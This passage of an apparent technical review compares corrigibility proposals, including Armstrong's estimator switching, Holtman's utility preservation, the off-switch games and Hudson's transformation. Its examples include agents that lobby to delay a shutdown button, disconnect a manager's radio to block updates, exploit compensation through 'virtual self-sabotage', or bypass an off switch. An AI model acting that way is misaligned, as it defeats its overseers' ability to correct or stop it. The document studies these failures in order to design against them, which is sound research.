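The hedonistic agent would adopt either predictor. Its ideal would be an estimator that predicts a reward of 1 with certainty on every turn, just as the chess agent's ideal goal gives everything a score of 1. The ignorant agent wouldn't care whether its predictor was perfect or terrible, and would refuse the perfect one if installing it reduced its reward by even 0.01. Only the realistic agent adopts the good predictor and rejects the bad one.

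The designers therefore want an agent that ignores how a new goal would affect its later actions, because an agent that is realistic about its goal will resist correction. They also want it to take into account the effect of a new estimator, since an agent that is ignorant about its estimator won't improve it. V with a fixed judge meets both requirements.

This requires the agent to predict how it would act with its new estimator and its old goal, even if it will never have both at once. Armstrong's model separates the goal from the estimator, so the question has a clear answer. The answer may be much less clear when the same learned parameters both predict and evaluate.

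V also doesn't make the agent indifferent to changes other people make to its estimator. Suppose the designers want to install a perfect predictor, but ρ₁ wrongly gives it only a 20% chance of being right. The agent expects 0.2 with the new predictor and 0.5 without it, so it has a reason to stop the designers.

### When reward depends on the agent's beliefs

An agent can also have reason to keep a worse estimator if its reward function takes its beliefs as input. Everitt and Hutter consider such reward functions as a remedy for sensor tampering. In their example of tampering, an agent rewarded for the diamonds in its view can add fake ones.

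Hibbard had proposed one remedy, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent's *predictive model* summarises its past actions and observations in a *belief state*, which it uses to predict the next observation. The reward function takes this belief state as input. The warehouse robot with a photograph over its camera would then get no reward from the picture, because its history includes putting the photograph there, and an accurate model would take that into account.

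A later revision of the paper, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors, analyzes how such an agent would evaluate a change to its predictive model. Two models can store the same belief differently. Suppose both assign 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would interpret the second as 90% probability of state 2. If the agent switched to the second model, it would start pursuing the opposite outcome, even though nothing in the world had changed.

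As with changes of goal, the result depends on whether the agent considers the effects of the change. Everitt and Hutter trace these effects with causal diagrams. An action taken now can change the model the agent uses next turn, which affects its next action and, through that, the state of the world. The agent evaluates that state with its present model and reward function. An agent that considers this whole sequence may want to preserve its predictive model. An agent that ignores it assumes that its later actions will still be based on its present model, so it has no reason to influence later models. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

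Suppose the warehouse robot's reward function reads the first number in its belief state as the probability that a parcel has reached its destination. With its present model, the robot gets 80% of parcels there. A more accurate model would let it achieve whatever it was aiming for 95% of the time, but stores the two numbers in the opposite order. With that model, the robot would work to keep parcels from arriving, and only 5% would. (These numbers are illustrative, and the present model makes all the estimates.)

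| Option | Value if the robot considers the change | Value if it ignores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Adopt the more accurate model | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Adopt it and adjust the reward function to match | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The robot that considers the change refuses the more accurate model if nothing else changes, but wants it if the reward function changes to match. Everitt and Hutter note that changing both is a second way to preserve the objective. The robot therefore has an incentive to preserve the meaning of its belief states, but no reason to prefer inaccurate predictions as such.

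In the guessing game this problem can't arise, because the reward depends only on the guess and the coin, not on the probabilities ρ₁ or ρ₂ assigns. Armstrong's estimators also return probabilities of named events, such as heads, so a new estimator can't reverse their meaning. Changing the estimator affects only how often the agent guesses correctly, so the agent has reason to replace it whenever the new one is known to be better.

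Compensation resembles a belief-based reward, because C also depends directly on the agent's estimates. But the compensated agent maximises what it will actually receive, so it gains from an estimator that makes the payment larger. An agent with belief-based rewards would have the same incentive if it maximised the reward it later received, and could, for example, adopt a model that always classified the parcel as delivered. The agents that Everitt and Hutter recommend have no such incentive, because they evaluate the future using their present model and reward function.

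The designers may also want to train the predictive model further after deploying the robot, which can change how the model stores beliefs. A robot that ignores such changes will accept the training, whereas one that considers them may resist it. If the robot ignores them, the designers will have to check that the reward function still reads the belief states correctly. Everitt and Hutter add that even with a stable model, the agent could earn reward without completing the task by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

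The robot considering the change must also use its present, less accurate model to arrive at the figure of 0.95 before it can want the more accurate one.

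## Can a weaker estimator recognise a stronger one?

In the guessing game, ρ₁ can do no better than chance, yet Armstrong assumes that it correctly rates ρ₂ as perfect. Without this assumption, the agent would not switch. A person choosing an expert also has to judge someone who knows more than they do. Philosophers have worked out when it makes sense to adopt an expert's opinions, and much of their work also applies to estimators.

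### Methods that recommend themselves

In 1971 David Lewis asked which methods of learning from evidence a person could trust. He called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no other method is more accurate. A method that fails this test is like a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine over itself, so that readers who trust its advice have to stop relying on the magazine that gave it.

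*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that philosophers usually measure accuracy in such a way that, when expected accuracy is calculated from a set of probabilities, that set scores better than any other particular set. Squared error has this property. If an estimator gives heads a probability of 0.5, that answer has an expected squared error of 0.25. An answer of 0.9, still assuming a 0.5 chance of heads, has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41.

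ρ₁ can rank ρ₂ above itself without breaking this rule, because the rule compares ρ₁ only with fixed answers, and ρ₂'s answer is uncertain under ρ₁. ρ₂ will give heads a probability of either 1 or 0. As a fixed answer, each of those numbers has an expected error of 0.5 under ρ₁. But ρ₁ assigns probability 1 to ρ₂ answering 1 if heads comes up and 0 otherwise, so ρ₂'s expected error under ρ₁ is zero.

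In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for trusting one's own later opinions, known as *Reflection*:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Skyrms extended Good's theorem to almost any change of belief under this condition, which says that anyone who learns what their later probability will be should adopt it now. In 1988, Haim Gaifman used the same form to define an expert. A source is an expert for someone if they would adopt its probability for an event on learning what that probability was. The perfect predictor is an expert for ρ₁ in this sense, because ρ₁ is certain of heads given that ρ₂ is certain of heads.

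### Handing over every decision

Reflection fails if the expert isn't certain what its own probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert *modest*, in a different sense from Lewis's. Suppose either *a* or *b* holds, and the expert's probability for *a* is 0.7 if *a* holds and 0.4 if *b* holds. Anyone who learns that the expert's figure is 0.7 can infer that *a* holds and should be certain of it, but Reflection requires them to give it a probability of 0.7. An estimator with limited computing power could easily be modest, because it may not have worked out how it would answer every question.

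A popular repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if it learned its own probabilities. Some very bad experts pass this repaired test. Suppose an expert always gives the true case a probability of 0.2 and the false one 0.8. If it learned its own probabilities, it could work out which case is true, so it passes. But anyone who let it choose their bets at even odds would lose all of them.

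This expert also passes a test for average bias. Someone who gives each case a probability of 0.5 expects the expert to give *a* an average probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as their own estimate. An estimator can therefore be unbiased about both cases and still be worse than useless.

Dorst and colleagues propose a stricter test. One estimator should defer to another if it expects to do at least as well by letting the other make *any* decision as by making the decision itself. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*. With E₁ for expectations under the current estimator and E₂ for expectations under the new one, it is

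E₁(X | E₂(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

for every quantity X and every number *t*. If the current estimator learned only that the new one puts X at *t* or higher, it would put X at *t* or higher too. The proof covers any finite number of possible cases and allows for modest experts.

The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of events. In one of their examples, someone gives three possible cases probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. This person would pass the same kind of test for the expert's probability of any event, including its probability given another event. But they expect to lose 0.26 on a bet that pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert has one of three possible sets of opinions, and under each the bet has an expected gain of at least 0.3, so the expert would always accept it on the person's behalf.

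The perfect predictor passes the test for any quantity that depends on the coin, because its estimate always equals the true value. In the guessing game, ρ₁ could therefore let ρ₂ make any decision about the coin, not just the guess.

### A bet at 0.90

The tails-leaning estimator fails the test. It gives tails probability 1 in 60% of cases, and is right in five sixths of those. Let X be 1 for tails and 0 for heads. When this estimator's estimate of X is 1, the expected value of X under the 50/50 estimator is only 5/6, so the condition fails for any *t* above 5/6.

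Armstrong's *Example of double indifference* offers the agent one side bet, and with the illustrative price of 0.25 this weakness doesn't show. The tails-leaning estimator adds 0.35 from the bet, compared with 0.25 for the 50/50 estimator. Now suppose the ticket costs 0.90 and still pays 1 on tails. An agent using the 50/50 estimator declines it and neither gains nor loses. An agent using the tails-leaning estimator buys it whenever that estimator predicts tails. It gains 0.10 in the half of cases where tails comes up and loses 0.90 in the tenth where the prediction is wrong:

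0.5 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = −0.04.

At a price of *c*, adopting the tails-leaning estimator adds 0.5 − 0.6*c*, which is negative when *c* is above 5/6, the same threshold at which Total Trust fails.

| Price of the ticket | Keep the 50/50 estimator | Adopt the tails-leaning one | Consult the tails-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
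| 0.90 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

Which estimator is better depends on the decisions the agent will face. If it will face one ticket, priced at either 0.25 or 0.90, adopting the tails-leaning estimator gains 0.10 in the first case and loses 0.04 in the second. Switching has a positive expected gain if the chance of the 0.25 price is above 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that can predict its future decisions can add up the expected gains and losses, as Armstrong's value function does, without needing Total Trust. Total Trust matters when the agent can't predict those decisions, which is likely for a system meant to handle many different tasks.

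Measuring accuracy doesn't avoid this dependence. The tails-leaning estimator is much better by average squared error, at 0.1 compared with 0.25 for the 50/50 one. It would also earn 0.075 more on average if the ticket's price were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. But the 50/50 estimator would be more accurate under a measure that puts most of its weight on mistakes that matter at prices between 0.90 and 1. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds only if the new estimator's expected accuracy is at least as high as the old one's on *every* reasonable measure, and they count a wide range of measures as reasonable. They also give an example in which an expert has a lower expected squared error on every yes-or-no question and still fails the test.

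An agent that hands over decisions without Total Trust can even lock in a loss. Dorst and colleagues give a general recipe, which works here as follows. Before the switch, someone offers the agent a contract with a fee of 0.02. It pays the agent 0.90 if the tails-leaning estimator wrongly predicts tails, and costs the agent 0.10 if it correctly predicts tails. The 50/50 estimator values the contract at

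0.1 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.02,

so the agent signs. It then switches and buys the 0.90 ticket whenever its new estimator predicts tails. Whatever it wins or loses on the ticket, the contract cancels, so it loses the fee of 0.02 in every case.

The agent can avoid all of this by consulting the tails-leaning estimator instead of adopting it. When that estimator predicts tails, the agent would assign tails a probability of 5/6 and decline the ticket at 0.90.

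Consulting a new estimator may be better than replacing one's own with it, even when the new one deserves trust. The blog post *local trust* describes Alice, a weather forecaster. When she puts the chance of rain at 75%, the listener puts it at 70%, thinking she is slightly overconfident. But if the listener learns only that she is at least 75% sure, they put it at 75%, because this includes the days when she is certain. The listener would rather let Alice handle any bet on rain than bet without her forecast. They would do better still to hear her forecast first and then bet, using 70% when she says 75%.

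Alice is an expert only about rain. Dorst and colleagues prove that handing over every decision about a question requires Total Trust for that question, and they conjecture that Total Trust is also enough. An expert can have Total Trust for a single question and still be biased. One of their examples, applied here to the coin, has four equally likely cases. The expert's probability for tails is 1 and 0.6 in the two cases where the coin lands tails, and 0.6 and 0 in the two where it lands heads. The expert deserves to make every decision about the coin, even though its average probability for tails is 0.55 and the true frequency is 0.5.

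Without the second term, D, Armstrong's compensatory reward C would penalise an agent for adopting this expert, as it penalises adopting the tails-leaning estimator. In his coin toss, C would average 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the agent might reject an estimator that it could trust with every decision about the coin.

### An advantage in computation

The discussion so far has assumed that the current estimator, ρ₁, can assess the new one, ρ₂. If ρ₂ had simply seen more evidence, ρ₁ could do this by ordinary Bayesian reasoning about what that evidence might be. But in Armstrong's game the environment is deterministic, and ρ₂ may do better only because it can finish a calculation that ρ₁ can't.

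The uncertainty of ρ₁ is then logical, like the warehouse robot's uncertainty about a delivery schedule it hasn't had time to work through. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who hasn't worked out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but knows that a computer is calculating it.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any arithmetic.

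The same holds for the guessing game. If ρ₁ contains a full description of the environment, the theory requires it to give the correct side a probability of 1, so it can't give heads 0.5 and ρ₂ can't improve on it. Armstrong's example therefore needs a ρ₁ that breaks the rules of ordinary probability. The calculations in the previous sections still work if we treat heads and tails as both possible, even though one of them is logically impossible. But the theory no longer explains why ρ₁ should give heads 0.5, or how confident ρ₁ should be in ρ₂.

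I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later writers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, suggested enforcing the rule about implications only once someone has proved the implication. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves the probability unspecified before then, and that is when the agent has to use ρ₁ to decide whether to switch.

### Switching only after a proof

An agent could avoid probabilities of this kind by switching only when it can prove that the new program is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It runs an initial program alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its reward and whatever its designers know about the environment. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward than continuing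 to search for a better one.

A proof can give an agent the knowledge that Armstrong's game requires. The agent might prove that ρ₂ computes the same outputs as the environment, but faster, without finding out which side will come up. If its axioms about the environment are true, it would then know that ρ₂'s error is exactly zero, as Armstrong assumes.

Few useful predictors are likely to come with such a proof. If the designers trained ρ₂ on past games and it has been right 10,000 times in a row, that is strong evidence that it is reliable, but it doesn't prove anything about the next game. The machine could use this record only if its axioms let it derive probabilities from the record. Schmidhuber also acknowledged that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful improvements have no proof and the machine has to ignore them. The Gödel machine therefore fully meets Armstrong's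 requirement when it finds a proof, and otherwise keeps ρ₁, however good ρ₂ is.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof is even harder when the successor also acts on proofs. Suppose the warehouse robot enters an aisle only after proving that the aisle is clear. It wants to install a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. The robot can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it wants a general guarantee, such as "if the successor proves that aisle 7 is clear, then aisle 7 is clear".

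Löb's theorem rules this out. *Embedded Agency* explains that, by this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the robot could prove the guarantee for aisle 7, it could therefore prove, without checking, that aisle 7 is clear. With a guarantee for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones, so a consistent robot can't have such a guarantee for a successor as strong as itself.

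This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. A robot can get around it by choosing a successor with weaker axioms, whose proofs it can trust. But that successor would need a weaker successor in turn, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Armstrong's game avoids the obstacle as long as the agent only has to check what ρ₂ calculates, because the agent can prove that two programs give the same output without trusting everything ρ₂ might prove. The obstacle becomes a problem if the new estimator will choose further estimators based on its own proofs, as a Gödel machine's new code may well do.

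An agent that compares its own actions by proof can also make a simpler mistake. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of what each choice would lead to. If it proves that taking $5 gives $5 and taking $10 gives nothing, it takes the $5. But then "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing" is true, because the agent never takes the $10 and in logic any "if" statement with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent will find this proof if it searches long enough, so it will always take the $5.

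An agent that chose its estimator in this way might prove that switching to ρ₂ would earn nothing, and so keep ρ₁. The proof would be valid because the agent wouldn't switch. Searching short proofs first solves the $5 and $10 problem, since there is a short proof that taking the $10 earns $10. But *Embedded Agency* notes that the misleading proofs can also be short, and that they don't get much longer when the environment is harder to predict. Armstrong designed his environment to be hard to predict.

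### Trust without proof

*Logical Induction* drops the requirement for proof. It describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process gradually produces theorems. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so at a probability of 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove many results about logical inductors.

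If the guessing game goes on for many rounds, two of these results together put the inductor in nearly the same position as ρ₁. (Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss the game.) One result is that, for statements that look random to every efficient strategy, the inductor's probabilities approach the rate at which such statements are true. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to a late digit of π being a 7. If heads comes up in half the rounds and no efficient strategy can find a pattern, it will learn to give heads about 50%.

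The other result concerns a series of statements that are all provable and easy to write down. The inductor learns to give them probabilities close to 1, often long before it could check them. The statements "In round *n*, ρ₂ names the side that comes up" form such a series, because anyone with enough time could run both programs and confirm each one. The inductor can therefore be almost sure that ρ₂ is right while giving heads a probability of 0.5. It could also learn from the frequencies that a less reliable predictor is right in five sixths of the rounds where it names tails.

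A logical inductor handles the Löbian obstacle in a similar way. If its axioms are consistent, it learns to give a probability close to 1 to the statement that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from them, though it never becomes certain that they are consistent. This length can grow as fast as any computable function. The inductor can learn to trust stronger axioms than its own in the same way. For example, an inductor that starts from the standard axioms of arithmetic can learn to trust those of set theory, which can prove that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent.

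Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor trusts its own later probabilities. Its estimate today of any quantity in an easily written series approaches its estimate today of what it will estimate on a given later day. This is Armstrong's condition for sequentially unbiased estimators, except that it holds only approximately and in the long run. A further result says, roughly, that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about *p*,

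for any statement φ in such a series. If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of φ, it would now give φ at least about 95%, even if φ currently seems unlikely. This has almost the same form as Total Trust for the probability of a single event. A more general version covers other quantities with values between 0 and 1.

Reflection itself would be too strong here, because a statement can refer to the probability that the inductor will give it. Let φ be "the inductor will later give φ a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so anyone who learns this should give φ a probability of 0, but reflection requires 0.5. The theorem avoids this conflict by blurring the threshold, so that today's inductor never conditions on the exact later probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version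 of the work, describes this as "limited-precision access" to the later beliefs. With only this access, today's inductor gives φ a probability of about 0.5 when the later probability is very close to 0.5.

The theorem about self-trust doesn't cover Armstrong's case, because it concerns one inductor on two different days, and ρ₂ may be a completely different program. The inductor can still learn to rely on ρ₂ from the series of statements about ρ₂'s guesses, but only for the questions that the series covers. If every past ticket cost 0.25, the inductor can work out from those frequencies that the tails-leaning estimator would do badly at 0.90. But it can't assume that a predictor with a good record on coins will forecast blocked aisles equally well.

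The guarantees also concern long series of statements and hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how soon the probabilities become accurate are poor. Armstrong's agent plays once, and no theorem establishes how accurate an inductor's estimate of ρ₂ will be on turn 1. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, including which questions to work on next. If installing ρ₂ reduces the agent's reward by 0.18, an inductor can supply a probability that ρ₂ is right, but the agent needs a separate procedure to decide whether the switch is worth that loss.

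## What later corrigibility proposals assume about the agent's beliefs

Most later work on corrigibility gives the agent a fixed probability estimator, so the agent never has to decide whether to replace it. But each proposal relies on some quantity that makes correction acceptable to the agent, such as a compensating reward or a prediction, and this quantity usually depends on the agent's beliefs. To compare the proposals, it helps to ask whether the estimator is fixed, who computes the quantity, and what would happen if the agent could alter the computation.

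### Payments computed from the true environment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate their methods with a robot at a concert venue where only adults may drink. Early in the evening, it hands out wristbands to show who is over 18, and it loses a point whenever a human spot check finds a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are adults, the robot judges age correctly from looks two thirds of the time, and humans check 1% of guests. The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

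To stop this, the designers give the robot a compensatory reward, C, when it moves to the bar. C is the most reward it could still have earned at the door minus the reward it will earn at the bar. Subtracting the bar reward cancels any gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging by looks.

The proof assumes that the agent knows and uses the true environment, μ. If the agent has only an estimate of μ, Armstrong and O'Rourke say the designers must apply the methods to that estimate instead. This keeps the agent indifferent, but C then depends on an estimator that the agent might be able to change.

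Another of their methods has the same weakness, although it doesn't compensate the robot for a change of goal. It rewards the robot for serving people who *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't observe who would have one, so the reward for a drink is the probability that the guest is an adult minus the probability that they aren't. For a guest who looks old enough, that is about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A robot that could choose the estimator used to calculate its rewards would therefore choose one that assigns probability 1 to every guest being an adult, because every drink would then earn a reward of 1.

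Armstrong and O'Rourke also acknowledge that an agent that deleted C "wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward". This weakness underlies Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection that C offsets any damage the agent does to its later performance. Suppose a factory agent expects 200 from its old goal and 100 from its new one. C makes up the difference of 100, which brings the total to 200. If the agent changes itself in a way that halves its earnings from the new goal to 50, C rises to 150 and the total is still 200.

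They suggest subtracting slightly less, by multiplying the second term by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent's total is 201 if it leaves itself alone and 200.5 if it halves its later earnings, so it has a small reason to protect its future performance. But it would expect only 200 if its goal stayed the same, so it would also have a small reason to cause the change. In their model the change comes at a fixed time, so the agent can't act on that reason.

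### A perfect predictor, and one that learns

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. It makes ten cars per turn and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six turns people will press a button, and from then on the reward for each petrol car will be -2. The agent can build one car fewer on a turn and use the freed capacity to lobby people to press the button later. Without any extra reward to compensate for the press, it lobbies. Holtman then added a reward at the moment of the press, equal to the value of continuing under the old goal minus the value of pursuing the new one. The agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power he showed, including one at which a single turn of lobbying could delay the press by five turns.

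Holtman's compensating reward looks like C, but its second term is the value that an agent with only the new goal would achieve from the same position, so the reward doesn't change if the real agent does worse. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, petrol cars would be worth 200 and electric cars 100, so the compensating reward is 100. If the agent alters its future goal and makes only half as many electric cars, it still receives that 100, and its total falls from 200 to 150. This answers Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection. Holtman proved that his agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour as long as there is some chance that people will press the button.

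However, the agent can exploit the gap between itself and the imagined agent. It could build a device that reads its reward function and halts electric car production if it finds only the new goal there. The real agent has a combined reward function, which covers both goals and the payment, so the device never halts anything. But it would halt the imagined agent, so the second term drops from 100 to 0, the payment rises to 200 and the total to 300. (These values are illustrative, and leave out the price of the device.)

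Holtman called this "virtual self-sabotage". The agent changes the world so that the correct answer to a hypothetical question is more favourable, which increases its extra reward even though its predictions contain no errors. He discovered the problem because he couldn't finish his proof without assuming that the world responds identically whichever of the three reward functions the agent has. An appendix gives a more complicated way to calculate the extra reward that doesn't need this assumption.

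The proof also assumes that the reward functions give the same values whichever agent uses them, and that one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. To show how the last assumption can fail, Holtman described a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it will delete the payment rule. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Holtman warned that too large a penalty would make the agent spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites and give in to implausible threats.

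The agent in Holtman's simulation can't change its predictor to gain reward, because he placed the predictor outside the simulated world. The predictor is also perfect, since the agent plans by running a copy of the simulator. Holtman argued that his proofs remain valid for a learned estimator if it is consistent enough at each moment. He cited his assumption about reward functions for this, but the only assumption that refers to predictions is a different one, that the world treats the three reward functions alike. The agent can be indifferent to the button even if the learned estimator is inaccurate, because the estimates of the new goal cancel even when they are wrong.

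But inaccuracy can still lead to bad decisions. Holtman warned that a powerful agent will seek out the "prediction noise" in the weak parts of its model. Suppose ten plans are each worth 5, and the estimator is equally likely to rate each one 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one plan will almost certainly have an estimate of 6, and the agent will choose one of those. If the estimator makes larger errors about unfamiliar plans, the agent will tend to choose unfamiliar plans. Holtman proposed that the agent estimate its uncertainty about each prediction and discount the plan's value accordingly. He didn't work out such a discount, and it would be too small if the agent underestimated its own uncertainty.

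### Deferring to someone who knows more

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent needs no compensating reward because it is trying to do what a human wants and isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the warehouse robot thinks there is a 60% chance that moving a shelf is worth 2 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Moving the shelf at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows the right answer will allow the move only when it is worth 2. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than either alternative, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

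Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compared this result to Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free observation from which the robot learns whether the action is worth more than zero.

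The robot must also believe that the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. If it thought the owner allowed 70% of moves at random, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a human who sometimes makes mistakes as allowing an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, waiting for permission to move the shelf is worth about 0.95, still more than the 0.8 from moving it without permission. With β = 2, waiting is worth 0.73, and the robot would rather bypass the switch. They didn't always consider this a defect, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

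*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. So an estimator that never reports uncertainty is dangerous in this case, even if it is usually right.

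Because none of the robot's reward depends on its estimates, it gains nothing by distorting them. If it adopted an estimator that was certain the move was good, it would act at once, which is worth 0.8 by its current estimate, while waiting is worth 1.2. But a more accurate estimator can remove the reason to wait. If the robot could predict perfectly what its owner wanted, it could make only the good moves and get 1.2 without asking. Asking an owner with β = 1 would then only risk a wrong refusal. Bypassing the switch would do no harm if the predictor were perfect, but the robot would also bypass it if it mistakenly believed the predictor was perfect.

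Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that even a robot that knows what people want may need an off switch, because the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, such as a fact that would make the robot's plan disastrous.

The robot may also know something that the human doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has file-deletion code written for either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the human knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the computer's version is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer and is worth −5.

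The human and the assistant are both perfectly rational in this example. The assistant benefits from asking about the newer code because the human will refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. With refusal worth 0, asking is worth 2.5 and running the code immediately is worth 0. But if the assistant also asked about the older code, the human would give the same answers and so refuse it on version 1.0, the only version it suits. Asking would then lose 3 half the time, so the assistant runs the older code without permission.

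*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The first reason recalls Skyrms's point that Good's theorem covers only agents that are certain they will update correctly. In the basic game the human operates the switch, so the robot doesn't have to interpret the decision. But suppose the robot asks its owner about the shelf and then decides for itself, and thinks there is a probability *m* that it will take the answer the wrong way round. Asking is worth

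1.2(1 − m) − 0.4m = 1.2 − 1.6m,

which is less than the 0.8 from acting at once if *m* is above 0.25. A robot that doubts its own updating may therefore have a good reason not to ask.

The second reason can apply even to a robot that updates perfectly. If it initially assigns zero probability to the move being harmful, no answer from its owner can change that, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The robot then gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the owner will wrongly refuse gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

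### Rewarding a prediction about rejected updates

The off-switch game works only if the robot is already trying to serve the human's preferences. Hudson objected that giving a robot this aim is an open problem. His corrigibility transformation starts from almost any goal and lets the agent reject updates without penalty. The designers reward each action with the long-run value it would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates, and they add a small bonus for accepting them. The agent is *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the present turn's reward.

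Suppose the warehouse robot expects 8 from deliveries if its goal stays the same and 2 if it accepts an update. It could also pay 1 to disconnect the manager's radio, so that no update arrives. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are worth:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver and reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Deliver and accept updates | 2 | 8.1 |
| Disconnect the radio and reject updates | 7 | 7 |
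| Disconnect the radio and accept updates | 7 | 7.1 |

Under its original goal, the robot would reject updates but have no incentive to disconnect the radio. After the transformation, it accepts updates and still has no incentive to disconnect the radio.

Hudson's main theorem uses exact long-run values. To prove that the agent also performs as well as before, he assumed that the world responds the same way whatever goal the agent has, apart from the chance of an update. He expected any departures from this assumption to help his agents, because people would be more willing to cooperate with them. With learned values, the agent still prefers accepting updates to rejecting them however inaccurate the estimates are, because the same estimate applies to both and only the bonus differs. But the robot's choice about the radio does depend on accuracy, since it would disconnect if the estimator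 overestimated the value of disconnecting by more than 1.

The transformation also gives the agent no reason to distort its estimator. The designers can give the agent its reward after it has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. A change of beliefs then comes too late to raise that reward, and a myopic agent doesn't care about later rewards. In Armstrong's coin toss, the agent would gain nothing by becoming certain of heads. In the guessing game, it would still switch to the perfect predictor, because the long-run value of switching includes the correct guess on the next turn.

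Hudson considered the objection that this "just kicks the problem up a level". An agent might learn a distorted version of the original goal that values having an easier goal, and its predictions of long-run value would then favour tampering. He replied that the agent learns the original goal entirely from actions it takes while pursuing the transformed one, so training should select against such distortions. Designers could also switch the agent between several corrigible goals during training.

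The predictions raise two practical problems. First, an agent that always accepts updates stops producing evidence about what happens when it rejects them. Hudson's remedy is to take actions that accept updates but have the system occasionally reject one anyway, so that the agent keeps learning what rejection leads to. He also suggests reusing evidence from turns without an update, when accepting and rejecting have the same effect. Second, designers can check predictions only for the action the agent takes. The *critic*, the part of the system that makes the predictions, may therefore gain by misrepresenting other actions to steer the agent towards one that is easy to predict. Hudson proposes a zero-sum contest between two critics, which removes this gain.

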